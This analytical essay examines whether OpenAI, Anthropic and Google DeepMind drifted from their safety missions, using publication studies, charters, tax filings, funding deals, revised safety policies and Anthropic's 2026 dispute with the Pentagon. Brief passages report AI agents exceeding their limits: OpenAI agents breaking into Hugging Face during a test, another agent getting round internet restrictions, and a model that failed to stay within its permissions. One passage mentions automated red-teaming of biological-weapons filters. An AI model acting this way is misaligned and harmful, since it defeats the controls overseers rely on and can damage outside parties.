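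These numbers are from the period before chatbots, and the funding of 118 of the 267 professors was unknown. If none of those 118 had taken company money, the overall figure would be 29 per cent. The data weaken the suspicion that companies singled out their likely critics. Of all the professors who worked on AI and whose funding was known, 48 out of 83 had received company money, also 58 per cent. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim to show that companies intended to influence anyone, and they did not compare what professors with and without company money wrote.

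*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring priorities. It sorted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by topic. The papers, published between January 2020 and March 2025, came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The companies increasingly wrote about testing models and about alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people intend. Research on bias came mostly from the universities. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

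The figure for the universities was 6 per cent, so they neglected these subjects almost as much, although they had no products to protect. One likely reason, according to Strauss and colleagues, is that companies keep the records of how people use their models, so outsiders have little to study. The companies also devoted 16 per cent of their generative AI papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12 per cent for the universities.

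The 4 per cent figure is also rough. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so a paper that mentioned hospitals counted as medical, but one that mentioned only doctors and patients might not. They left out system cards, the reports that developers publish about individual models, although these are a main place where developers discuss risks such as persuasion.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices to commercial incentives and to a preoccupation with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. Which explanation is right matters for a study of mission drift, because both would produce the same list of publications. A company founded to prevent an AI catastrophe that publishes mainly on alignment is pursuing its stated mission, even if its critics think it chose the wrong problem, whereas a company that dropped its work on persuasion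 because the results made a product look bad would have drifted.

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney and Guest (2024) sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into nine approaches to safety and considered how much reason the companies had to pursue each. They identified three approaches that had few or no papers and that the companies seemed unlikely to become much keener to pursue. Later researchers could check whether a company puts serious money into any of these three, which would show a commitment to safety that commercial incentives could not easily explain.

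A rise in the number of safety papers is also weak evidence of a change in priorities, because AI research has grown so fast. *Whose Safety?* draws on 69,290 papers from ten major conferences. The largest, NeurIPS, contributed 1,898 papers in 2020 and 5,286 in 2025, so an organisation could have nearly tripled its safety papers and only kept pace with the conference. The share of an organisation's papers that are about safety is a better guide than the total, but it also needs a comparison. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* counted almost as many purely safety papers (2,874) as purely ethics papers (2,959) at the conferences it covered, so a company that publishes mostly on safety stands out, though it has not drifted if it has done so from the start.

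Companies also influence the wider field, so it is not a clean comparison group. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that 12 per cent of industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, against 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. If university researchers follow the work they cite, comparing companies with universities would understate the companies' influence. Highly cited researchers may also attract more company money, so the difference in citations may partly reflect selection.

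Counting words instead of topics has similar difficulties. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) examined the language of OpenAI's publications and found that texts for a wide audience mostly refer to safety and seldom to ethics. Ethics comes up most often in three texts, from 2018, 2019 and 2020, two of which OpenAI wrote with outside partners. The study suggests that working with academics gave the company more reason to discuss ethics. But all three texts are early, so OpenAI could equally have come to discuss ethics less as it grew and began selling products.

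Published papers are also a poor record of what people are working on. Google DeepMind published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, and Strauss and colleagues think it may have held research back for competitive reasons. A company can stop publishing on a subject while a team inside still works on it. Papers also take time to appear. If a company cut its persuasion team from 12 people to two, papers from the old projects might keep coming out for another year, and a count of papers would not show the cut.

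## Developers' charters and safety policies beside their corporate deals

Developers' leaders make promises in charters, tax filings and safety policies. Readers can compare successive versions of these documents and check which investments came before each change. This may reveal a shift in priorities that a developer's papers don't, because it can go on publishing the same kinds of papers after its priorities have changed. The documents record only what a company was willing to promise, but the training pauses of 2026 offer some evidence about whether companies kept their promises.

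### OpenAI's Charter and its first investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its 2018 Charter gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI also promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI first. This would typically apply once the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

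In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but capped what they could earn. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and OpenAI's non-profit would get anything beyond that. OpenAI said it would need billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Microsoft invested $1 billion four months later.

OpenAI continued to state its promise to rivals after it took on investors. When it announced its capped-profit company, it wrote that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values even if its investors got nothing. In an essay on AGI in February 2023, a month after Microsoft had announced a far larger investment, OpenAI cited the same promise as a way to avoid a race. This is evidence that not every deal removed a safeguard, but it is weak because the promise required nothing of OpenAI while no rival was close to AGI.

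In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that put less emphasis on AGI and, as Euronews (2026) pointed out, no longer included a promise to step aside. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that makes people "do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology broadly. That view may explain why OpenAI now talks less about AGI, but not why it would stop offering to help a rival, since helping a rival is also a way of giving up that power.

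Competition explains the omission better. By 2026 OpenAI had several close rivals, at least one of which claimed to put safety first, so somebody might have asked OpenAI to honour the clause. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the company has withdrawn the promise. Because OpenAI left the old promise online while publishing principles that omit it, outsiders have no definite decision to object to.

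### The word "safely" in OpenAI's tax filings

American charities must describe their mission every year on a public tax form, and the tax authority can use it to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's wording from these forms for each year from 2016 to 2024.

In 2016 OpenAI wrote that it wanted to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", help the world build safe AI, and share its plans openly. It dropped the promise of openness from its tax return for 2018. In the return for 2021, OpenAI changed its stated aim from helping the world build safe AI to developing and deploying safe AI itself. In the return for 2022 it added that its AI would "safely" benefit humanity, and its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023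 has the same wording. In the return for 2024, OpenAI replaced the whole statement with one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

OpenAI's filing for 2024 dropped the mention of safe AI that every earlier filing had included in some form. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the word "safely" had been in all the earlier filings, but the wording Gioino reproduces includes it only in those for 2022 and 2023.

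Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who noticed the deletion, connects it to OpenAI's transformation into a business increasingly focused on profit. He wrote that it would be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission didn't explicitly mention it. OpenAI told Gioino that the words changed "to serve the same goal". The 2018 Charter gives this some support, because the new sentence nearly repeats the mission stated there, so OpenAI didn't invent it to please its latest investors.

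OpenAI's removal of the phrase about financial return is better evidence of drift than its removal of "safely". OpenAI kept the phrase about financial return on its forms for 2019 to 2023, although its subsidiary already had investors who hoped for a return, so the business had changed years before the text did. The form for 2024 also gave less warning than its date suggests, because it came out in November 2025, after OpenAI had finished changing its legal structure.

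### What investors and state officials each got in 2025

In late 2024 OpenAI announced $6.6 billion in funding. According to Gioino, the money would turn into debt unless OpenAI restructured into a more conventional company whose investors could own shares without a cap on profits. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, Microsoft 27 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. Two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank finalised a $41 billion investment, according to BOOM.

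This is the clearest case of investor influence at any developer, because the funding terms specified the change the investors wanted and the penalty for not making it.

Gioino says OpenAI's foundation ceded 74 per cent of its control, but owning shares is different from controlling a company. Delaware's attorney general, who could have challenged the plan in court, published the conditions on which she would not object. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop the release of a model, even one that falls within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Directors may not consider shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety.

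OpenAI's original proposal, published in December 2024, would have put the for-profit company in charge of its own operations and left the non-profit to run charitable projects. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* opposed the plan, arguing that OpenAI's founders had created a legally enforceable duty to favour the public over investors. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

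Resource dependence theory can explain both halves of this bargain. OpenAI needed capital from investors and consent that only state officials could give, and each group got part of what it wanted. However, the foundation's powers may prove weaker in practice than on paper. Almost the same people sat on both boards when the new structure took effect, so foundation directors who wanted to dismiss the company's board would have had to dismiss themselves.

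### DeepMind and an owner that could refuse

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014. DeepMind's founders obtained a promise that an ethics board would oversee how Google used their technology. Google never published the board's membership, so outsiders could not tell what it did. Without a public text, outsiders cannot compare old and new versions, so they have almost no basis for accusing a company of drift.

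The founders later spent years negotiating for more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had proposed a legal structure like a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks that year. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, to form Google DeepMind.

DeepMind had little to bargain with because Google already owned it and paid its bills. DeepMind's accounts for 2019 record that the parent group waived £1.1 billion of its debts. Google also had a business reason to refuse, since it hoped to use the research it was funding in its products. By 2023, OpenAI's release of ChatGPT had given Google another reason to bring its laboratories together. The failed bid left DeepMind's founders with no independent means of resisting if Google later wanted to change the laboratory's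 priorities, though it doesn't prove that those priorities changed.

### Anthropic's trust and its investors

Anthropic's founders tried to avoid this position. In September 2023 they announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company who would gradually gain the right to choose most of its board. Amazon announced its first investment in Anthropic that month, worth up to $4 billion, and Google promised up to $2 billion in October.

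Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was slow to use its powers. TIME had reported that the trust would appoint three of the company's five directors by November 2024, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company's website listed only four directors in May 2025.

By October 2026, when Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public, the trust had authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven co-founders will together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters. A separate class of shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", normally carries no vote. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, adds that Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12 per cent.

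Amazon and Google can't outvote the founders, but they can still have influence as suppliers. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A developer that delays a model may miss such a target, and its leaders will know this even if Google never mentions it. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* puts Anthropic's named contracts for computing power at about $637 billion and its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at $11.56 billion. At that rate, paying for the contracts would take nearly 14 years of revenue. Anthropic's revenue is growing fast, but the company can only afford the contracts if that growth continues.

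It is less clear how far the trust could counter this pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This judgement is based on the trust's structure and members. For example, Anthropic announced the appointment as trustee of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, who is an expert on financial crises but has no background in AI. A decision that Anthropic's leaders wanted and the trust prevented would be better evidence of the trust's power. The company's safety policy requires the board to consult the trust before changing the policy, but doesn't require the trust's consent.

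### Anthropic's scaling policy before 2026

That policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the first safety framework of its kind. Anthropic published it in September 2023, six days before it announced Amazon's investment. It set out AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which matched stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered models that could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards (quoted by PC Gamer).

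Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, which the company widened long before it dropped the pledge. Williams and Freund trace the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 it added a footnote saying that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case it would also press the US government to regulate. The exception, originally limited to emergencies, now covered something that could easily happen in ordinary competition. Anthropic presented this version of the policy as "more flexible and nuanced".

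In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to define AI Safety Level 4 (ASL-4) by the time it reached ASL-3. It dropped the promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards that May, Obsolete reported that the company had still not published the ASL-4 tests. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said the company had a defined process for changes. Anthropic had disclosed the change in a marked-up PDF, but not on the main page listing past versions.

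The other retreat came on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, and concerned theft of the model by insiders. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders. In the changelog to version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. It says that these people are more likely to bypass the safeguards than to steal the model, and that very few employees could steal it.

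The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it a week before the standard first applied. The obvious alternative explanation is that Anthropic could not yet protect the model from its own best engineers and changed the standard to match what it could do. This clause would have mattered a lot to a team with a launch date but little to an investor.

The same release is also the best evidence that the policy affected Anthropic's conduct. The company had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it applied them because it couldn't rule out the need, and it built filters for dangerous biological content to meet the standard.

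### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its safety policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, but much of what it had promised to do alone, including security strong enough to stop theft by most states, is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

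Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could greatly speed up AI research in two situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk of catastrophe, in which case it will delay until its own precautions are as good. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a careless rival, neither promise may apply, because the lead may be too short to count and the rival isn't safe. Critics worry most about this situation, and a close race is likely to produce it.

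Anthropic (2026) defends the change on several grounds. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Some safeguards may also be beyond any one company, since the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Williams and Freund report the further argument that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model was dangerous, because the admission could force it to stop.

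The central argument, though, is about collective action. If careful developers pause and careless ones don't, the careless ones will set the pace, and the world may be less safe. Whether this is right depends partly on how others would respond to a pause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 8 per cent if Anthropic carries on alongside careless rivals, 10 per cent if it alone pauses, and 2 per cent if everyone pauses. Pausing is then safer if there is more than a one in four chance that it would get everyone else to pause too. Williams and Freund similarly write that a pause would have been a credible signal and could have prompted wider action.

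Critics also object to how Anthropic presented the old pledge. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider any developer's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the pledge was firmer than it was. They still came to view version 3.0 fairly favourably, because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause and would rather it admitted this.

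In place of the pledge, Anthropic now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it calls a roadmap. The goals are not binding, but Anthropic has met at least one. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding ways round its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. Anthropic set this goal and judged its own success, as it does with most of the roadmap. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have made firmer promises with little downside, such as a minimum number of staff for each goal.

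Anthropic has also kept revising its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. The next month's *Risk Report* (2026) listed updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A threshold that the company can revise every few months is a poor baseline for judging whether it has drifted, though frequent updates may be sensible in a fast-moving field, and Anthropic records them.

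### The pauses of 2026

Anthropic slowed down for safety at least twice later in 2026, which suggests that version 3.0 did not mean it would stop doing so. In August it announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In November it postponed the start of training for its next major model until January, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, including some senior technical leaders.

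Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the November delay. He called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that developers must slow down enough to get through the coming period safely.

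By delaying training, Anthropic went beyond what it had promised. The month before, Mowshowitz had concluded from the share prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Critics can fairly point out that the delay was short, that Anthropic chose its length, and that it came while the company was preparing to sell shares and asking for legislation. But if Anthropic had cared only about the share sale, it could have impressed investors more easily by starting training on time.

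OpenAI's pauses followed accidents. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, after another agent got round restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. A company with no safety mission might have done the same to avoid lawsuits and new regulation, so these pauses are weak evidence of OpenAI's priorities.

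OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative. Reuters reported in September that the company had dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold, but it did so during a public scandal about agents that had exceeded their permissions, and another such incident might have hurt the company more than the delay.

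In 2026, both companies acted more cautiously than the changes to their documents suggested. OpenAI held back a model on safety grounds after removing safety from its mission statement, and Anthropic delayed training after withdrawing a pledge to pause. A company that weakens its written commitments therefore doesn't necessarily care less about safety. But voluntary restraint is also convenient for the companies, since their leaders can decide when to end it, and rivals and governments can't rely on them to repeat it.

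Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, nevertheless thinks Anthropic's overall record has moved away from its mission. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces Calvin's list of examples, which includes version 3.0, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy use of AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden many state AI laws. Amodei answered with a list of choices that cost the company money, including strict filters on biology, a delayed model, a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and a clash with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz accepts that these costs were substantial. The two lists are compatible, because a developer can make real sacrifices for safety in some decisions and put growth first in others.

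### Investors, competition and imitation

The table sets the main changes beside the deals that came before them.

| Change | Deal before it | Company's reason | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic widens its exception to cover rivals (October 2024) | Amazon completes its $4 billion investment, March 2024 | A more flexible policy | Anthropic expected the race to get closer |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its security standard (May 2025) | $3.5 billion funding round, March 2025 | Insider theft adds little to these risks | Security was not ready for a launch eight days later |
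| OpenAI removes the cap on profits (October 2025) | $6.6 billion that would become debt without a restructuring | It needs capital on ordinary terms | Investors demanded it |
| OpenAI cuts safety from its tax-form mission (published November 2025) | The same restructuring | New words for the same goal | Profit now ranks higher |
| Anthropic drops the pledge to pause (February 2026) | $30 billion funding round, 12 days earlier | Pausing alone could put careless developers ahead | A pause had become too expensive |
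| OpenAI omits its promise to assist a rival (April 2026) | SoftBank's $41 billion, December 2025 | Power over AGI should be spread widely | Rivals were now close enough for the promise to matter |

The timing of these policy changes is weak evidence that deals caused them, because these companies raise money so often. If a developer announced a deal every four months, half of its policy changes would fall within two months of the last deal by chance. Investors' demands are better evidence, but the removal of OpenAI's profit cap is the only change linked to a known contract term. OpenAI changed its legal form in the direction its investors wanted, which is consistent with co-optation theory. Anthropic did not change its safety policy in any way that Amazon or Google wanted more than other investors would have.

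Anthropic told Business Insider that version 3.0 reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of regulation, Firstpost reports. The Wall Street Journal gave a similar explanation, which Mowshowitz considers oversimplified but not wrong. Anthropic has an interest in blaming its rivals, but Google DeepMind also wrote, in February 2025, that it might follow its safety framework only if other developers adopted similar measures. DeepMind gets its money from its parent company rather than from funding rounds, so it should have had less need of such a clause if pressure from outside investors were the main cause.

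Imitation may have helped these clauses spread. Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks since Anthropic published the first, according to Williams and Freund. Anthropic extended its exception to competitors in October 2024, Google DeepMind added its condition four months later, and OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a clause that let it adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. One would expect this order if the others were copying an admired organisation. However, the clauses differ in wording, and companies in the same race could have had the same idea independently. Imitation is a better explanation for why developers have similar frameworks than for why they weakened them.

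Competition therefore best explains the weaker safety policies, and investors best explain OpenAI's new legal form. The two causes are hard to separate completely, since developers need so much capital only because their rivals are spending so much. Anthropic's finances allow one rough comparison. When it delayed training in November 2026, it had recently reported about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and under resource dependence theory a company with that much cash should feel freer to slow down. But it had also just raised $30 billion when it dropped its pledge to pause, so a shortage of money doesn't explain that decision well.

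## Military contracts and government safety institutes

Investors and governments can both withhold money from an AI developer, but a government can also shut the developer out of whole markets or order it to supply its product. Governments now buy AI from these developers, and some also run institutes that test the developers' models. The ministers who oversee those institutes may want the same companies to grow.

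### Military limits before the contracts of 2025

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept reported that month that OpenAI had deleted the phrase in a rewrite, which the company said would make the policy clearer. The new version still banned customers from developing weapons or harming people. OpenAI said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as helping the US military's research agency, DARPA, protect widely used software. In December 2024 it agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defences against drones. Six months later it won a contract worth up to $200 million from the US Department of Defense.

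In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build weapons, or surveillance tools that violated international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI contracts on the same scale as OpenAI's.

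OpenAI and Google both loosened their rules before they signed these contracts. They may have done so to win the business, or they may have changed their minds about national security as Russia fought in Ukraine and Chinese developers caught up. Google's change looks more like mission drift, because Google had once given up a military contract on principle. TIME reported that about 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts. Google loosened its rules nine months later.

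### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic was also selling to the military before 2025. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic gave the Pentagon's suppliers a looser usage policy than it gave its ordinary customers, which allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system selects and attacks targets by itself.

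These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. The Pentagon seems not to have minded the limits for about two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and then the July 2025 contract.

That autumn the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its AI platform for staff, GenAI.mil, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also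 said that a promise to obey the law would not be enough to limit surveillance, because existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal. According to WFMD, an American radio station, he also said it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. Going by their public statements, the two sides disagreed mainly about who could rule out these uses, and less about what the Pentagon would do. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, complained that Anthropic's terms would constrain the Pentagon "beyond what is in the law". He also said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. A military commander could reasonably object to calling a supplier during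 an operation, although Anthropic had offered the exception as a way to relax its rules.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, the day Anthropic's revised safety policy took effect without its old pledge to pause. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

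### The penalties and the two rulings

The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He signed formal designations on 3 March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

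These penalties gave the government far more power over Anthropic than the value of the contract suggested, because they threatened much more revenue. A contract of up to $200 million over two years averages at most $25 million a quarter, or about 0.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. But Anthropic told Lin's court that the full penalties could reduce its revenue for the year by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company to ask what the designation meant for them.

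Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. Lin, in California, suspended the penalties on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. She relied partly on timing. No supply chain risk appeared in the government's records until the dispute was public. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government had also withdrawn its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivering it.

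The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under the other law. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September, two of three judges upheld the exclusion. They accepted that Anthropic's restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. They also gave weight to a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude from a military operation abroad, which had left the Pentagon unsure whether it could rely on the model. Lin had given the refusals and the dispute less weight. The best-known refusals involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the penalties that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

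The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. The law in Lin's case concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as manipulation, whatever the company's motive. Most leading developers train their models to refuse some tasks, so they could fall under this definition too. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that a contractor would now have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

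The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit thought it acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term. If Lin is right, a company might be able to refuse quietly but not explain its refusal publicly, which is more worrying for anybody who relies on developers to warn the public. The appeals court's account is worse for a developer that wants to keep its limits, because refusing alone would be enough to bring the penalty.

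On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant the rehearing because it had reversed several earlier rulings in the executive's favour.

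Lin's order and the D.C. Circuit's ruling both stand for now. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the order still blocks the broader penalties, but the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own contracts. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had planned to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

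### What OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion and says it kept similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement in which OpenAI said its contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The Pentagon seems at first to have accepted from OpenAI the limits it had punished Anthropic for demanding.

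The wording accounts for part of the difference. The contract language OpenAI published at the end of February allowed the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, and the Pentagon can change its own policy. A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He had just lost business to OpenAI, but he was right that a limit is weaker when it depends on rules the customer can rewrite.

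OpenAI also sees its role differently. It said in July that companies like itself should help inform decisions about military use, "not make them alone". Its lead for national security strategy, Caroline Zier, was previously deputy chief of staff to the Secretary of Defense. She may know better than most people which limits the Pentagon would accept, but she may also find its position more natural than an outsider would.

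The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had accepted similar terms and would let the Pentagon use its models on classified work for any lawful government purpose. The reported contract discouraged mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. Google had removed its weapons pledge a year earlier, so it had no public rule to cite when the Pentagon asked for these terms.

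Supporters of the Pentagon's position can argue that elected leaders, not companies, should decide how a country defends itself. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, as Lin said it was free to do, but a weaker reason to stop other companies from dealing with a supplier that refuses. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider.

### Whether a dependent company can refuse

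Anthropic's refusal shows that a developer can defy a powerful partner and survive. It is also evidence against the charge that Anthropic had drifted, because the company knowingly risked billions of dollars for limits it said were essential to its founding purpose. But it had already dropped most of its other restrictions on military use. The refusal may have helped its reputation, and the government's lawyers pointed out that its valuation had risen since the dispute began.

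Few organisations could have done the same. Anthropic had many other customers, rich investors and good lawyers. Suppose a smaller AI company earned $50 million a year, $40 million of it from defence contractors. The same penalties could remove 80 per cent of its income, and it might run out of money before a court ruled. Resource dependence theory predicts that this company would accept the clause, even if its founders cared about safety as much as Anthropic's do.

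Parts of the government also depended on Anthropic, even though the Pentagon called the company a risk. In April 2026, during the court case between the two sides, officials discussed using Mythos, Anthropic's new model for finding security flaws, and news reports said the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun to deploy it. On 1 December Anthropic made a newer version available to approved US public-sector security teams on a government cloud service. According to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed software flaws in four months. The participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic did not publish how serious they were.

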